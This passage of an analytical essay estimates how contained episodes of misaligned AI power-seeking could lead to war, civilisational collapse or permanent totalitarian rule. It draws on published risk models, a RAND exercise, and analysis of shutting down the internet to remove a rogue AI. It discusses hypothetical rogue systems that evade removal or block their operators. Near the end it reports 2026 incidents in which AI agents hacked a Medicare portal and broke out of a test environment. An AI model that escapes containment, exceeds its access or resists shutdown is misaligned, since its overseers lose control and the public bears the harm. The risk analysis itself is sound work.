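This works because no future in the example has both a war and a takeover attempt. If some did, a catastrophe could appear in both terms, and the six-war problem would return. The commenter's own example, an engineered pandemic that kills indirectly by causing a war, would be counted twice in a list with headings for pandemics and wars. Adding the probabilities that each hazard is the final mechanism avoids this. A future has only one final mechanism, so the sum is valid as long as the list of mechanisms is complete. Even then, the sum gives the gross risk after an episode, which can differ from the episode's net effect on total risk.

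## Where power-seeking ends and misuse or structural risk begins

Lists of AI risks often have separate headings for misuse and for the effects of AI on competition between states. The war in the shipping example could plausibly go under competition or misalignment. Anyone who estimates the risk from power-seeking alone has to decide when to attribute a catastrophe to human decisions rather than to the AI system.

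### Accidents, misuse and structure

Writers on AI policy often divide risks into misuse, where people use AI unethically, and accidents, where AI systems behave in ways nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, add a structural perspective, which looks at how a technology changes the incentives of the people around it. They give the example of European railways before the First World War. On one account, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation, so the railways contributed to the war even though they worked as intended and nobody misused them.

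AI could weaken nuclear deterrence by helping one state find another's missiles and submarines. The second state might then fear losing its ability to retaliate, and so escalate early in a crisis, even if it only wanted to defend itself. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that in that case AI would have raised the risk of nuclear war even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

Under this division, misaligned power-seeking counts as an accident, although that word poorly describes a port system that evades removal for five weeks. The war that follows is harder to classify. Country B's generals put their nuclear forces on alert because waiting looks more dangerous, not out of malice, and they may not be using AI at all. Zwetsloot and Dafoe complain that the accident and misuse perspectives tend to consider only the last step before the harm. In an indirect pathway, that step is often a human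 decision under pressure, so an analyst has to examine the whole sequence to see both the misaligned system at the start and the pressure behind the final decision.

Decisions like these can depend on chance. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes a Soviet submarine that US warships tried to force to the surface in October 1962. The crew had no radio contact and did not know whether a war had begun. The captain and the political officer agreed to launch a nuclear torpedo, but the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, happened to be aboard and talked the captain out of it. If Arkhipov had been on another submarine, a war might have followed, and people could have blamed the blockade, the depth charges, the radio silence or the captain.

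To tell when structure matters most, Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest asking whether changing one person's or one system's behaviour would have removed much of the danger. They compare this to asking why a slope is steep enough for an avalanche instead of what set the avalanche off. If A and B could have coped with almost anything except an attack by a system nobody could trace, the port system's objectives explain most of the war. If any long blackout would have led to war, their rivalry explains most of it.

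The categories also overlap. In 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed someone although it had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive system would compare badly with competitors' cars. This was an accident with a structural cause. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* therefore treats structure as a perspective on any risk. The paper says it makes no sense to ask what proportion of existential risk from AI is structural, so analysts can't simply list a figure for structural risk beside figures for accidents and misuse.

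Negligence is also hard to classify. In the comments on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one reader took the post to mean that much, perhaps most, of the existential risk could come from events that are negligent but not intended. Another commenter, Rohin Shah, saw less of a problem with the word "accident", since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Carlsmith faces the same difficulty when a developer deploys a system despite thinking it will probably seek power. He counts the power-seeking as unintended, and admits that this is not particularly principled.

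### Five cases on the boundary

Suppose that each of these cases ends in an existential catastrophe:

- **Mistaken attack.** A rogue AI system breaks into a state's military networks. The state blames a rival, and a nuclear war leaves survivors who never recover.
- **Emergency rule.** People shut down a rogue system, and a government uses the incident as a pretext for emergency powers that become permanent.
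- **Data-centre strike.** A rogue system is running in a rival's data centres. A state bombs them to stop it, the rival retaliates, and the war destroys civilisation.
- **Military escalation.** An AI system that runs a country's air defences escalates a crisis into a nuclear war without seeking power.
- **Gradual handover.** Companies and governments give AI systems more and more control until people cannot take it back. There is no attack, and no system resists correction.

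All five count toward total existential risk. The table's last column shows only what each adds to the risk that would disappear without contained episodes.

| Case | Direct disempowerment only | Every catastrophe that power-seeking sets off | Change in total risk due to episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken attack | Not counted | Counted | The extra chance of war |
| Emergency rule | Not counted | Counted if the government needed the incident | The extra chance of permanent rule |
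| Data-centre strike | Not counted | Counted | The extra chance of war |
| Military escalation | Not counted | Not counted | Nothing directly |
| Gradual handover | Not counted | Not counted | Nothing directly |

The mistaken attack is the easiest case because the war would not have happened without the intrusion. Emergency rule is harder because a government that wants a pretext may find another one, such as a bank failure or a terrorist attack. If the government already had a 70% chance of making its rule permanent, and the incident made this certain, the incident added 30 percentage points to that probability.

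Emergency rule also may not count as misuse, which means deliberately using AI to do harm. This government used an AI incident, not an AI system, and it might enforce its rule entirely with police and courts. Hendrycks and colleagues count censorship and mass surveillance by AI as malicious use, so a government that relied on those would qualify. If it used neither, one author could reasonably leave the tyranny out of an estimate for misalignment, and another could reasonably leave it out of an estimate for misuse.

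The data-centre strike might have prevented a takeover. That matters for judging whether the strike was wise, but it is not a benefit of the episode, because without the episode there would have been no takeover to prevent. If the state was wrong and no system had gone rogue, even the inclusive count would leave out the war, because fear of power-seeking would have caused it, not actual power-seeking.

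Carlsmith thinks people would correct a system that doesn't seek power before it could threaten everyone. This is convincing for an electrical grid, but much less so for a system that already controls weapons, as in the military case, because a nuclear exchange could be over before anybody corrected the system. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that accidents in automated warfare could spiral out of control before people could intervene. If the air-defence system also blocked its operators from switching it off, it would be seeking to keep power. The inclusive count would then cover the war, provided the operators could otherwise have stopped it.

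The gradual handover shows why the narrow count needs a condition about how AI systems gain power as well as who ends up with it. Humanity is permanently disempowered, as in premise 5. But premise 5 is about *power-seeking* that scales to that point, and the handover involves none.

### Slow harm without power-seeking

The last case follows an argument that Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They think economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems can't function without human work. A state that gets its revenue from taxing its citizens' labour has reasons to keep them productive and represented, and it would have far fewer if the revenue came from taxing AI profits instead.

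As AI systems replace workers, people lose income and, with it, influence over what the economy produces. The companies that benefit can spend some of their gains to change laws and public opinion, which makes the process harder to reverse. In the milder version, people stay rich while most economic activity stops serving human purposes. In the worse version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities.

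Kulveit and colleagues say this could happen without any coordinated power-seeking, and that aligning each system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent it. Their account seriously challenges Carlsmith's view that people can usually correct systems that don't resist. A company or country that restores human control may lose to rivals that don't, so correction can fail even if every AI system would obey an order to stop.

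It may also be hard to tell whether a gradual handover involves power-seeking. Carlsmith's examples of power-seeking include making humans more reliant on a system, and he notes that a misaligned system could gain power largely by providing valuable goods and services. Two economies could look the same for decades even if the AI systems in one were pursuing influence and those in the other were only doing the work companies gave them. Carlsmith's chain of premises could cover the first economy but not the second. Even in the first, people might be unable to identify a trillion dollars of damage while output was growing.

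Human intentions are no clearer. Carlsmith is concerned with disempowerment that AI systems impose on people, and he allows that sharing power with them might be right if people knowingly chose it. In a gradual handover, people choose many individual steps, perhaps without anyone choosing the result.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, count handing decisions to AI as a catastrophe only if people permanently lose both their influence over civilisation's direction and any realistic way to restore it. A country that lets AI systems run its ministries but can still replace them has not reached that point. The hard part of arguing that handing over decisions leads to catastrophe is explaining why replacement would become impossible everywhere.

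*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios and notes that they share the assumption that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. A frightening contained episode could interrupt that progress, for instance by leading governments to ban AI systems from running banks or ministries, and so might make a gradual handover less likely. Measuring the change in total risk would capture this benefit, so the table lists episodes as adding nothing *directly* in this case.

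*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a different slow process, the accumulative catastrophe, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a shock it might once have absorbed causes a collapse from which it can't recover. A decisive catastrophe, by contrast, is abrupt, like a takeover by a superintelligent system.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake media have destroyed trust, and criminals break into household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, governments can't coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

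The scenario leaves open who launched the attack, so it may or may not involve power-seeking. If criminals launched it, the trigger was misuse. If a network of hijacked devices launched it to gain resources or avoid removal, the trigger was power-seeking, and the inclusive count would cover the collapse. But a society that fragile might have collapsed a few years later after an ordinary blackout. In that case, removing the rogue network would reduce total risk very little, because most of the danger would come from whatever had made society fragile.

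Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as Covid-19 showed. Interconnection is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but it does not explain why survivors could never rebuild, which an existential catastrophe also requires.

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) assumes the least about technology. It argues that existing AI systems and those of the next decade could make other existential dangers worse, even if none of these systems is generally intelligent or seeks power. For example, fear of losing an AI race could discourage governments from cooperating, weaken safety precautions and increase investment in autonomous weapons.

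Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also acknowledge that AI could help people deal with existential risks, and they don't try to estimate the net effect. Their paper supports the claim that these routes exist, but not that AI has raised total risk.

Hendrycks and colleagues group both sudden and diffuse dangers under four headings: malicious use, AI races, organisational failures and rogue AI. Power-seeking is not central to the first three. In an AI race, for example, competition alone could lead companies to automate work until society depends on AI systems, and selection among those systems could eventually displace people. Under rogue AI, power-seeking is one mechanism alongside systems that pursue a flawed measure of success to extremes and systems whose goals drift over time. Carlsmith's premises therefore cover only part of one heading, though racing and careless organisations can make them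 more likely to hold.

All these accounts are reasons to expect a total estimate of existential risk from AI to exceed an estimate for misaligned power-seeking. They justify raising the power-seeking estimate itself only where slow harm makes a contained episode more likely or harder to survive. For instance, a society that no longer trusts its news or its neighbours might respond worse to the mistaken attack.

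### When misuse and misalignment are correlated

In *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, an anonymous academic computer scientist objected that Carlsmith's framing neglects correlations between catastrophes from misuse and catastrophes from misalignment. The reviewer objected to treating the two dangers as separate subjects but was not arguing for a higher number, and put the overall risk below 0.001%.

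Separate estimates of correlated dangers can both be correct, but an author has to consider each danger when estimating the other. A terrorist attack that used AI might weaken the governments that would otherwise contain a rogue system. It might also frighten them into regulating AI properly. The reviewer noted that warning shots and the corrections that follow might come from misuse as well as misalignment. Carlsmith's probabilities for premises 4 and 5 therefore depend partly on how much misuse happens, although misuse is outside his scope.

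An invented example shows how much correlation can matter. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careful or careless about AI. In a careful world, there is a 1% chance of a major misuse disaster that people survive and, independently, a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe from misalignment. In a careless world, each chance is 19%. A forecaster who doesn't know which world this is should give each outcome a 10% chance.

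After a misuse disaster, the forecaster should be 95% sure that the world is careless and raise the estimate for misalignment to about 18%. If the disaster also led to reforms that halved the risk from misalignment, the estimate would come back down to about 9%. These two large effects would almost cancel out, so someone who saw only the final figure might conclude that misuse was unrelated to misalignment.

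The correlation also affects the value of prevention. A programme that made every careless world careful would reduce each risk from 10% to 1%, and the chance of at least one of the two events from about 18% to 2%. A funder with only the misalignment estimate would count 9 percentage points of that roughly 16-point reduction.

Some events can also belong to both categories from the start. Hendrycks and colleagues count the deliberate release of uncontrolled AI agents as malicious use. If someone designs an agent to take power and it succeeds, its power-seeking is intended, so it isn't misaligned by Carlsmith's definition. If the agent then turns on its designer because of a flaw in its objectives, some of its power-seeking is misaligned. Estimates for misuse and misalignment could both include this takeover, or both leave it out.

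### What "caused by AI" covers

Forecasters have to draw the same boundaries whenever a question contains the word "cause". In its questionnaire for Carlsmith's reviewers, Open Philanthropy summarised his conclusion as "misaligned, power-seeking AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe before 2070". This summary is broader than his premises because, read alone, it could include the mistaken attack, which premise 5 excludes.

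The table shows how the five cases would be scored under this wording and two others. The 2023 survey of AI researchers asked about extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment caused by future AI *advances*. The Forecasting Research Institute's project on disagreements about AI risk asked about existential catastrophes caused by AI but excluded permanent tyranny. The scores assume that any collapse lasts the million years that the institute's definition requires.

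| Case | Carlsmith's reviewers | AI researchers | Forecasting Research Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken attack | Depends on "cause" | Depends on "cause" and "disempowerment" | Depends on "cause" |
| Emergency rule | Depends on "cause" | Depends on "cause" and "disempowerment" | No |
| Data-centre strike | Depends on "cause" | Depends on "cause" and "disempowerment" | Depends on "cause" |
| Military escalation | No | Depends on "disempowerment" | Yes |
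| Gradual handover | No | Yes | No |

"Cause" might mean only the last important step, which would exclude a war that generals chose to fight, or it might include an earlier event without which the war would not have happened. "Disempowerment" is also unclear. The survivors of a ruined civilisation have lost nearly all their power, but not to anyone, and the subjects of a tyranny have lost theirs to other people.

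None of these wordings clearly includes all five cases. The survey of AI researchers clearly includes the gradual handover, which all the counts of power-seeking leave out. Its median answer matches Carlsmith's 5%, but the two figures cover different catastrophes, so the match is weak evidence of agreement. Questions that ask only about human extinction caused by AI, like the one in the superforecasters' tournament, exclude all five cases unless everyone eventually dies.

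In his review of Carlsmith's report, Eli Lifland gave 30% for the six premises and 35–40% for any "AI-mediated" existential catastrophe, a broader category that could plausibly cover all five cases. The extra 5 to 10 points might include misuse, military accidents and gradual handovers, so they can't be used to estimate indirect pathways from power-seeking.

The gradual handover is especially hard to score against a deadline. Kasirzadeh quotes Ord's view that an existential catastrophe is a single decisive event, not a combination of events that is bad in sum. Unlike a nuclear war, a slow loss of control may have no date, so two forecasters could see the same events and disagree about whether the loss became permanent before 2100.

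Researchers studying indirect pathways could avoid most of these problems by asking for the probability of an existential catastrophe that would not have happened without misaligned power-seeking. They should define the outcomes, specify that later human decisions don't break the causal link, and limit the time between the episode and the first step towards catastrophe. The mistaken attack and the data-centre strike would then count, but military escalation and the gradual handover would not. Emergency rule would count if the government could not have imposed it without the incident.

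The mistaken attack would still be difficult to score, since the war happens because investigators blame the wrong culprit, and any surviving records might describe an ordinary attack by a rival state. The question should therefore be about what an investigator who knew all the facts would conclude, even if no such investigator survives.

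## From a contained episode to war, collapse or lock-in

The variable *q* covers three routes to catastrophe: war, collapse and lock-in. Estimating each route requires estimating how much a contained episode raises the chance of the intermediate event, such as a war, and how likely that event is to become an existential catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki want a separate argument for each step, because evidence for one doesn't automatically support the next. For example, a convincing argument that an AI incident would start a war could still give no reason to think humanity would never recover from it.

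### Blaming the wrong country

The war in the shipping example began with a mistake about who was responsible. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise about a similar situation, which the research organisation RAND ran four times. Participants played the senior officials who advise a US president during a crisis. In the first round, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and utilities has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and there are reports of similar attacks worldwide. Nobody knows who is behind it. In the second round, set a week later, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents outside anyone's control, which are spreading through the world's networks and have begun to take over factories.

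The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. An attack by China would be an act of war, and they thought the United States should respond assertively to pre-empt Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted the United States to cooperate rapidly with China to lock down networks. The players thought it would be very hard to do both, because the United States would be mobilising against the country whose help it needed. They also leaned towards more aggressive responses because they did not know whether more attacks were coming.

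Some measures, such as hardening military communications and isolating suspect data centres, made sense whoever was responsible. A government that took only these steps until it knew more would avoid much of the danger. The players also wanted to set up a back channel to China on rogue AI before any crisis.

The exercise doesn't give a probability of war. About 50 people took part, a third of them current or former officials, and they all played the American side. The researchers studied which judgements and capabilities the players thought important, and did not count how often a group chose to attack. The exercise is good evidence that a wrong attribution could reverse policy, but weak evidence about how often leaders would act on one.

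A war that starts this way might also be easier to stop than most. The two governments may have no quarrel worth a war, and once investigators find the real culprit, both have a reason to stop. In the shipping example, however, the exchange was over before anyone could identify the culprit.

### Attacking the right target

Governments could also start a war after identifying the attacker correctly. In the second round of the RAND exercise, the players' ideas for fighting back ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) describes how a nuclear warhead exploded at high altitude produces a pulse that can destroy wires and circuits by inducing voltages in them. A single explosion produces a strong enough pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so it would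 take 50 to 100 explosions to cover an area the size of the contiguous United States, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land.

The attack would look exactly like a pre-emptive nuclear strike to other nuclear powers, unless the attacking government had explained itself beforehand and been believed. Vermeer thinks these powers might well retaliate, and doubts that the option is viable, largely for this reason. A government that has read the study should reach the same conclusion. Bombing a few data centres in a rival's territory is probably more dangerous, because leaders could more easily persuade themselves that the fighting would stay limited.

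Lost trust does harm more slowly, because governments that blamed each other for an attack, even briefly, may cooperate less for years afterwards. In *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor*, a forum post under the name poppinfresh (2022), Stephen Clare says he thinks this kind of tension could block agreements on pandemics or new weapons and lead governments to develop dangerous military technology faster. But it could also speed up work on defences, and a divided world is less likely to make the same mistake everywhere at once. Clare was too unsure of the net effect to include it in his model. The effect of a rogue AI is even harder to predict, since it might give rival governments a common enemy.

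### How often a great-power war would be existential

Clare has the most usable numbers for wars that do break out. He gives about a 35% chance of a serious, direct conflict between great powers (the United States, China, India and Russia) by 2100. He puts the chance of a war deadlier than the Second World War at about 10%, and the chance of an existential disaster due to great-power war at 1 to 2%.

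Dividing 1 to 2% by 35% gives a crude estimate of the second probability, about 3 to 6% per war, averaged over very different wars. If only wars deadlier than the Second World War can be existential, the probability is 10 to 20% for those wars and zero for the rest. The right figure therefore depends on what sort of war an AI episode would cause. A war that began with nuclear forces on alert and communications down might be much worse than average, while an exchange of strikes on data centres might be much milder.

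More than 99% of the risk in the model comes from future weapons, which might be as far beyond nuclear weapons as nuclear weapons were beyond machine guns. Clare estimates that risk separately for a century with a great-power war and a century without one.

| Step | No great-power war | Great-power war |
|---|---|---|
| Governments develop transformative new weapons | over 50% | over 50% |
| Someone deploys them | 5–30% | 30–70% |
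| Their use causes an existential catastrophe | 0.1–15% | 0.5–25% |

The second column matters because *q* should include only the risk that the war adds. Suppose the chance of development is 60% with or without a war. Taking 50% and 10% for the later steps gives a 3% risk with a war, and taking 15% and 5% gives about 0.5% without one, so the war adds about 2.5 percentage points. This subtraction changes the result only a little here, much less than the choice of values within the ranges does. With the same 60%, the lowest values for a war give 0.09% and the highest give 10.5%.

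Clare warns that the numbers are not robust and says several academics he spoke to "kind of hated" the model, partly because it leaves out feedback between tension and technology. He also notes that his total is close to Ord's guess that great-power war accounts for a tenth of existential risk. That agreement is only mildly reassuring, since both estimates are based on intuition rather than data about wars of this kind.

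Nuclear weapons contribute surprisingly little to the modelled risk. If every route except future weapons accounts for less than 1% of that risk, the chance that a great-power war ends humanity's prospects by one of those routes is below 0.06%, or about 1 in 1,700. Clare thinks a large nuclear exchange has perhaps a 5% chance of causing a severe nuclear winter, and even a severe winter would probably leave survivors who recover. On these numbers, a shipping war after which nobody ever rebuilds is extremely unlikely. Readers who think nuclear winter is more dangerous than Clare does would have a higher estimate, but most of the risk in his model comes from weapons that don't exist yet.

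Some of those weapons may be AI systems. Clare calls AI's share of the risk a key question but doesn't answer it. In 2022 he did not think there was an arms race in military AI, though he thought that could change if tensions rose. He cited an estimate that military AI made up about 0.7% of the US defence budget in 2020.

The share matters because Carlsmith's estimate already includes part of it. Suppose a contained episode starts a war, and a losing government deploys military AI systems it would otherwise have kept in the laboratory. If those systems seek power and permanently disempower humanity by 2070, *d* already includes the catastrophe. If the government instead releases an engineered pathogen, or its AI weapons destroy civilisation without seeking power, the catastrophe should be counted in *q*.

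If half of the risk from future weapons is really the risk of AI takeover, the 3 to 6% falls to about 1.5 to 3%. Half is only an illustration. Someone who thinks AI is by far the most dangerous technology of the century should use a larger share, which means that most of the modelled danger of war is AI risk counted a second time. Their estimate for indirect pathways through war will then be low, even though their estimate for takeover is high.

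There is no good evidence for the first probability, the extra chance of war, but Clare's 35% provides a baseline. Spread evenly over the years from 2022 to 2100, it comes to about 0.55% a year, or 5% in any ten-year window. An episode that doubled the chance of a great-power war for a decade would then add about five percentage points. If each war carries a 3 to 6% risk of existential catastrophe, the overall risk would rise by roughly 0.15 to 0.3 points. Even an episode that made war certain would add no more than about 6 points, unless the resulting war was worse than the average one in the model.

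Clare's baseline may be too narrow, since it covers only four countries and leaves out smaller states that might build terrible weapons. Stefan Schubert, commenting on the post, suggested that countries such as Britain, France and Israel might matter more than their size implies if future technology is the main danger. A rogue system that spread through the world's networks could provoke conflict between any of these countries and a neighbour.

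### Switching off the internet

Collapse could result from efforts to stop a rogue AI system as well as from the system's attack. Carlsmith remarks that people might have to shut down the internet or destroy all computers to eradicate such a system. Modern societies need the internet and computers to distribute food, water and power, so an episode could count as contained because the system was gone, yet still leave people without the means to live as they had.

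Vermeer asked whether the United States could carry out a shutdown by itself at short notice, and found three ways to attempt one:

- The largest network operators could stop announcing the routes that tell data where to go. Most of these operators are probably outside the United States, and a capable AI system might set up new routes through machines it controlled.
- The 12 organisations that run the root servers of the domain name system, which turns web addresses into numerical ones, could switch them off. Nine are based in the United States. Stored copies would keep most look-ups working for about a day, and an AI system could simply use the numerical addresses.
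- Governments could physically disconnect the places where networks meet. There are more than 1,000 of these, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Cutting off the 10 to 20 busiest exchanges and the main groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private links would remain.

None of these would remove the rogue system from the machines it already occupied. People would have to hunt it down afterwards, without the internet to coordinate their work.

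An electromagnetic pulse might do even worse. Ordinary buildings weaken it, and a windowless building with metal siding cuts its strength tenfold, so data centres might survive a pulse that wrecked the electrical grid. Vermeer points out that such a pulse could hurt humanity's ability to respond more than it hurt the AI.

Vermeer also considers using other software against the rogue system. One proposal is a program that copies itself everywhere and uses up computing power so that the rogue system can't use it, and another is an AI system that hunts and deletes the rogue system. He thinks these are more promising but highly speculative. The self-copying program should ideally have an off switch, but he suggests that designers might leave it out because the rogue system could find and use it. Without one, people could defeat the rogue system and still have computers full of a program designed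 to spread and be hard to remove.

All this makes containment look harder than Carlsmith's remark suggests, which is a reason to raise *d*. But if a determined government can't switch off the internet, it is also unlikely to bring down civilisation by trying. A partial shutdown would kill people through failed hospitals, stalled deliveries and power cuts, but many regions would still have working systems. The pulse weapons are the exception, since 150 of them could damage grids across a tenth of the world's land.

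In a 2020 analysis of what would follow a worldwide collapse, Luisa Rodriguez defined one as an event in which nearly all the world's critical systems, including industrial farming, power, transport and effective government, produce little or nothing for more than six months. Most contained episodes would therefore fall far short of a collapse by that definition, as the shipping example did with its five-week shutdown.

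### Whether the survivors would recover

Rodriguez looks at three catastrophes of increasing severity. If half of all people died but buildings, roads and the climate were undamaged, she thinks human extinction within about a generation would be exceedingly unlikely. If 90% died and a nuclear winter followed, she thinks extinction would still be very unlikely. If 99.99% died, leaving 800,000 people, she calls it fairly unlikely. Her best guess is that extinction doesn't become more likely than not until the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

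She argues that survivors could live for a year or more on food left in shops and warehouses while they learned to farm and fish. Many people already have these skills, since probably between one and two billion are subsistence farmers. She takes seriously the cases of European explorers who starved where local people were thriving, such as the members of the Franklin expedition in the Arctic, but those explorers lacked knowledge that a large part of humanity still has.

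Survivors would also be scattered. If there are *n* groups, and each independently has a probability *p* of dying out, the chance that all of them do is *p* to the power *n*. If eight million survivors were split into 800 groups of 10,000, each with a 99% chance of dying out, the chance of losing them all would be 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000, it would be 45%, but it is much harder to believe that a group that large would have a 99% chance of dying out.

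The weak point is the assumption that each group's fate is independent of the others', as Rodriguez acknowledges. A nuclear winter affects every group in a hemisphere at once. A rogue AI might have a similar effect if dormant copies survived on the world's computers. Any group that restored a network would risk reactivating one, so survivors might reasonably leave their machines switched off for a long time, which would slow rebuilding but wouldn't kill them.

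A collapse could also be an existential catastrophe even if it is unlikely to cause extinction. Rodriguez explicitly sets aside endless stagnation, a second disaster and permanent dystopia, any of which could destroy humanity's potential while leaving millions alive. Her analysis rules out only extinction, which is easier to rule out than the other ways a collapse could become permanent.

Clare nevertheless draws on her work when he estimates the risk of a second disaster finishing off a world weakened by war, which he puts at about 1 in 10,000 per war. His other reasons are that recovery is usually quick and that disasters large enough to kill the survivors have historically been very rare. Europe did recover quickly after 1945, but the historical record mostly describes a world without nuclear weapons or engineered pathogens. A collapse caused by an AI episode would leave many of those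 weapons with frightened governments, though it would also leave fewer people able to build new ones. The risk could easily be ten or more times higher than Clare's estimate and still be small.

Sienicki and Sienicki note that survivors can recover without rebuilding today's institutions or technologies, as long as they keep or regain enough capacity for a viable future. By that standard, a world that took 500 years to industrialise again would have recovered. Collapse would be permanent only if every later attempt at recovery by every surviving society failed, and nobody has given a convincing account of what would cause that. Both probabilities therefore look low for collapse, since few episodes would bring down the whole world's systems and most of the worlds in which that happened would probably recover in time.

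### From emergency powers to permanent rule

It is easy to see how a collapse would be a disaster, but hard to see why it would last forever. The permanence of lock-in is easier to explain, because a government that wants to rule forever will work to stay in power.

Clare considers the case where the winner of a great-power war imposes its system on everyone. He gives a 1% chance that a war leads to a global totalitarian takeover, and a 1% chance that such a takeover is secure enough to be an existential catastrophe, for a combined chance of 1 in 10,000. The second estimate is so low because he requires that no variation in values survives anywhere and that there is no hope of any in the future.

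*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a later 80,000 Hours article by the same author, puts the risk at about 0.3% over roughly the next century, some thirty times the author's earlier figure. This is the product of a 25% chance that new technology, particularly AI, makes permanent rule technically possible, a 25% chance that some leader or group then tries to achieve it, and a 5% chance that they succeed. According to *David Althaus's shortform*, an earlier version of the article apparently put the risk at about 1 in 30,000, though Althaus thought the true risk was considerably higher.

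Estimates that change a hundredfold between drafts deserve little weight, but we can learn from why they differ. Clare's 1 in 10,000 applies only after a great-power war, whereas the 0.3% includes elected leaders who use an AI advantage against their own institutions, and international bodies that slowly become tyrannical. The two also use different standards. The article counts a single large country whose people never escape as one form of stable totalitarianism, while Althaus's estimate is for a regime that controls any non-trivial fraction of humanity's future. Neither would meet the war model's requirement that no variation remain anywhere.

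Past totalitarian governments fell because other countries defeated them, because their own people resisted, or because a ruler died and the successor changed course. 80,000 Hours argues that AI could remove all three threats. A state with much better AI than its rivals might not need to fear them. Automated surveillance could find dissidents before they organised, and autonomous weapons could fire on crowds where soldiers might refuse. A ruler could also instruct an AI system to keep enforcing the same policies after the ruler's death, with many copies and error correction to keep its goals from changing. 80,000 Hours recommends a report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman as the most extensive discussion of whether such enforcement would work.

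An AI system that enforced a dead dictator's wishes would not be misaligned, so premise 5 would be false even though nearly everyone had permanently lost power. If the dictator had needed a contained AI episode to take control, the catastrophe would count toward *q*.

The economist Bryan Caplan, whom the article quotes, gives a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government emerges in the next thousand years and lasts at least another thousand. At a constant rate, that is about 0.5% per century, close to the article's 0.3%. His conditional estimates are more useful here. He puts the chance at 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall and 25% if it falls to one.

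Governments might respond to an AI disaster by giving a single authority more power. A rogue system that crosses borders would be a strong argument for international inspectors, worldwide monitoring of large computers and the means to shut them down. The same measures could make a warning shot beneficial. But Caplan worries that fear of dangers such as AI will lead governments to create powers that a totalitarian movement could later capture. By his estimates, if an episode raised the probability of a single world government, rather than many countries, by one percentage point, the long-run chance of lock-in would rise by about a quarter of a point.

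A ban could also make permanent rule harder to achieve. In the 80,000 Hours calculation, if an episode doubles the chance that somebody tries to entrench their rule, from 25% to 50%, and nothing else changes, the risk doubles to about 0.6%. But if the episode also leads to strict limits on advanced AI, and these reduce the chance that permanent rule is technically possible from 25% to 10%, the risk is 10% × 50% × 5%, or 0.25%. That is slightly lower than if the episode had never happened.

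The outcome depends largely on whether the limits also bind the government that imposes them. An emergency law that closes private laboratories but exempts the security services would give one organisation the surveillance, the weapons and the only advanced AI in the country. Such a law is more worrying than one that applies to everybody, but politicians could defend both in the same words.

The main reason for optimism in the article is that other countries would have strong reasons to resist a totalitarian superpower. Althaus identifies this as a likely point of disagreement. The argument is weakest just after an AI disaster, when governments may be grateful to whichever country ended it and unwilling to start another fight. A contained episode could probably change the odds most through lock-in, which is also the route with the least evidence.

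### What followed the incidents of 2026

AI agents have broken into systems without anyone telling them to, and governments have had to respond. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent with fewer safeguards than the company's public models was researching medical spending. After failing to obtain restricted data from one Australian agency, it hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

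OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff found the email the next afternoon and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard about the incident nine days after the email and three months after the breach. OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records, deleted anything or kept its access.

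The political reaction was swift once it began. Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. His complaint was largely about the delay, which Kobie (2026) covers in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*. Three other government systems may also have been compromised. The government ordered a forensic investigation, set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and now has a stronger case for the AI safety law it wants to introduce in 2027.

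Another incident became public sooner. According to *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, a briefing by the law firm Sparke Helmore, OpenAI reported on 21 July that an agent had broken out of a closed test environment, reached the internet and compromised infrastructure belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Whether the Medicare breach was power-seeking is debatable. The agent gained unauthorised access, but apparently to finish its task, and OpenAI found no sign that it tried to keep that access. The harm was far below a trillion dollars. If the breach counts at all, it belongs among the small episodes in the term *s* × *r*.

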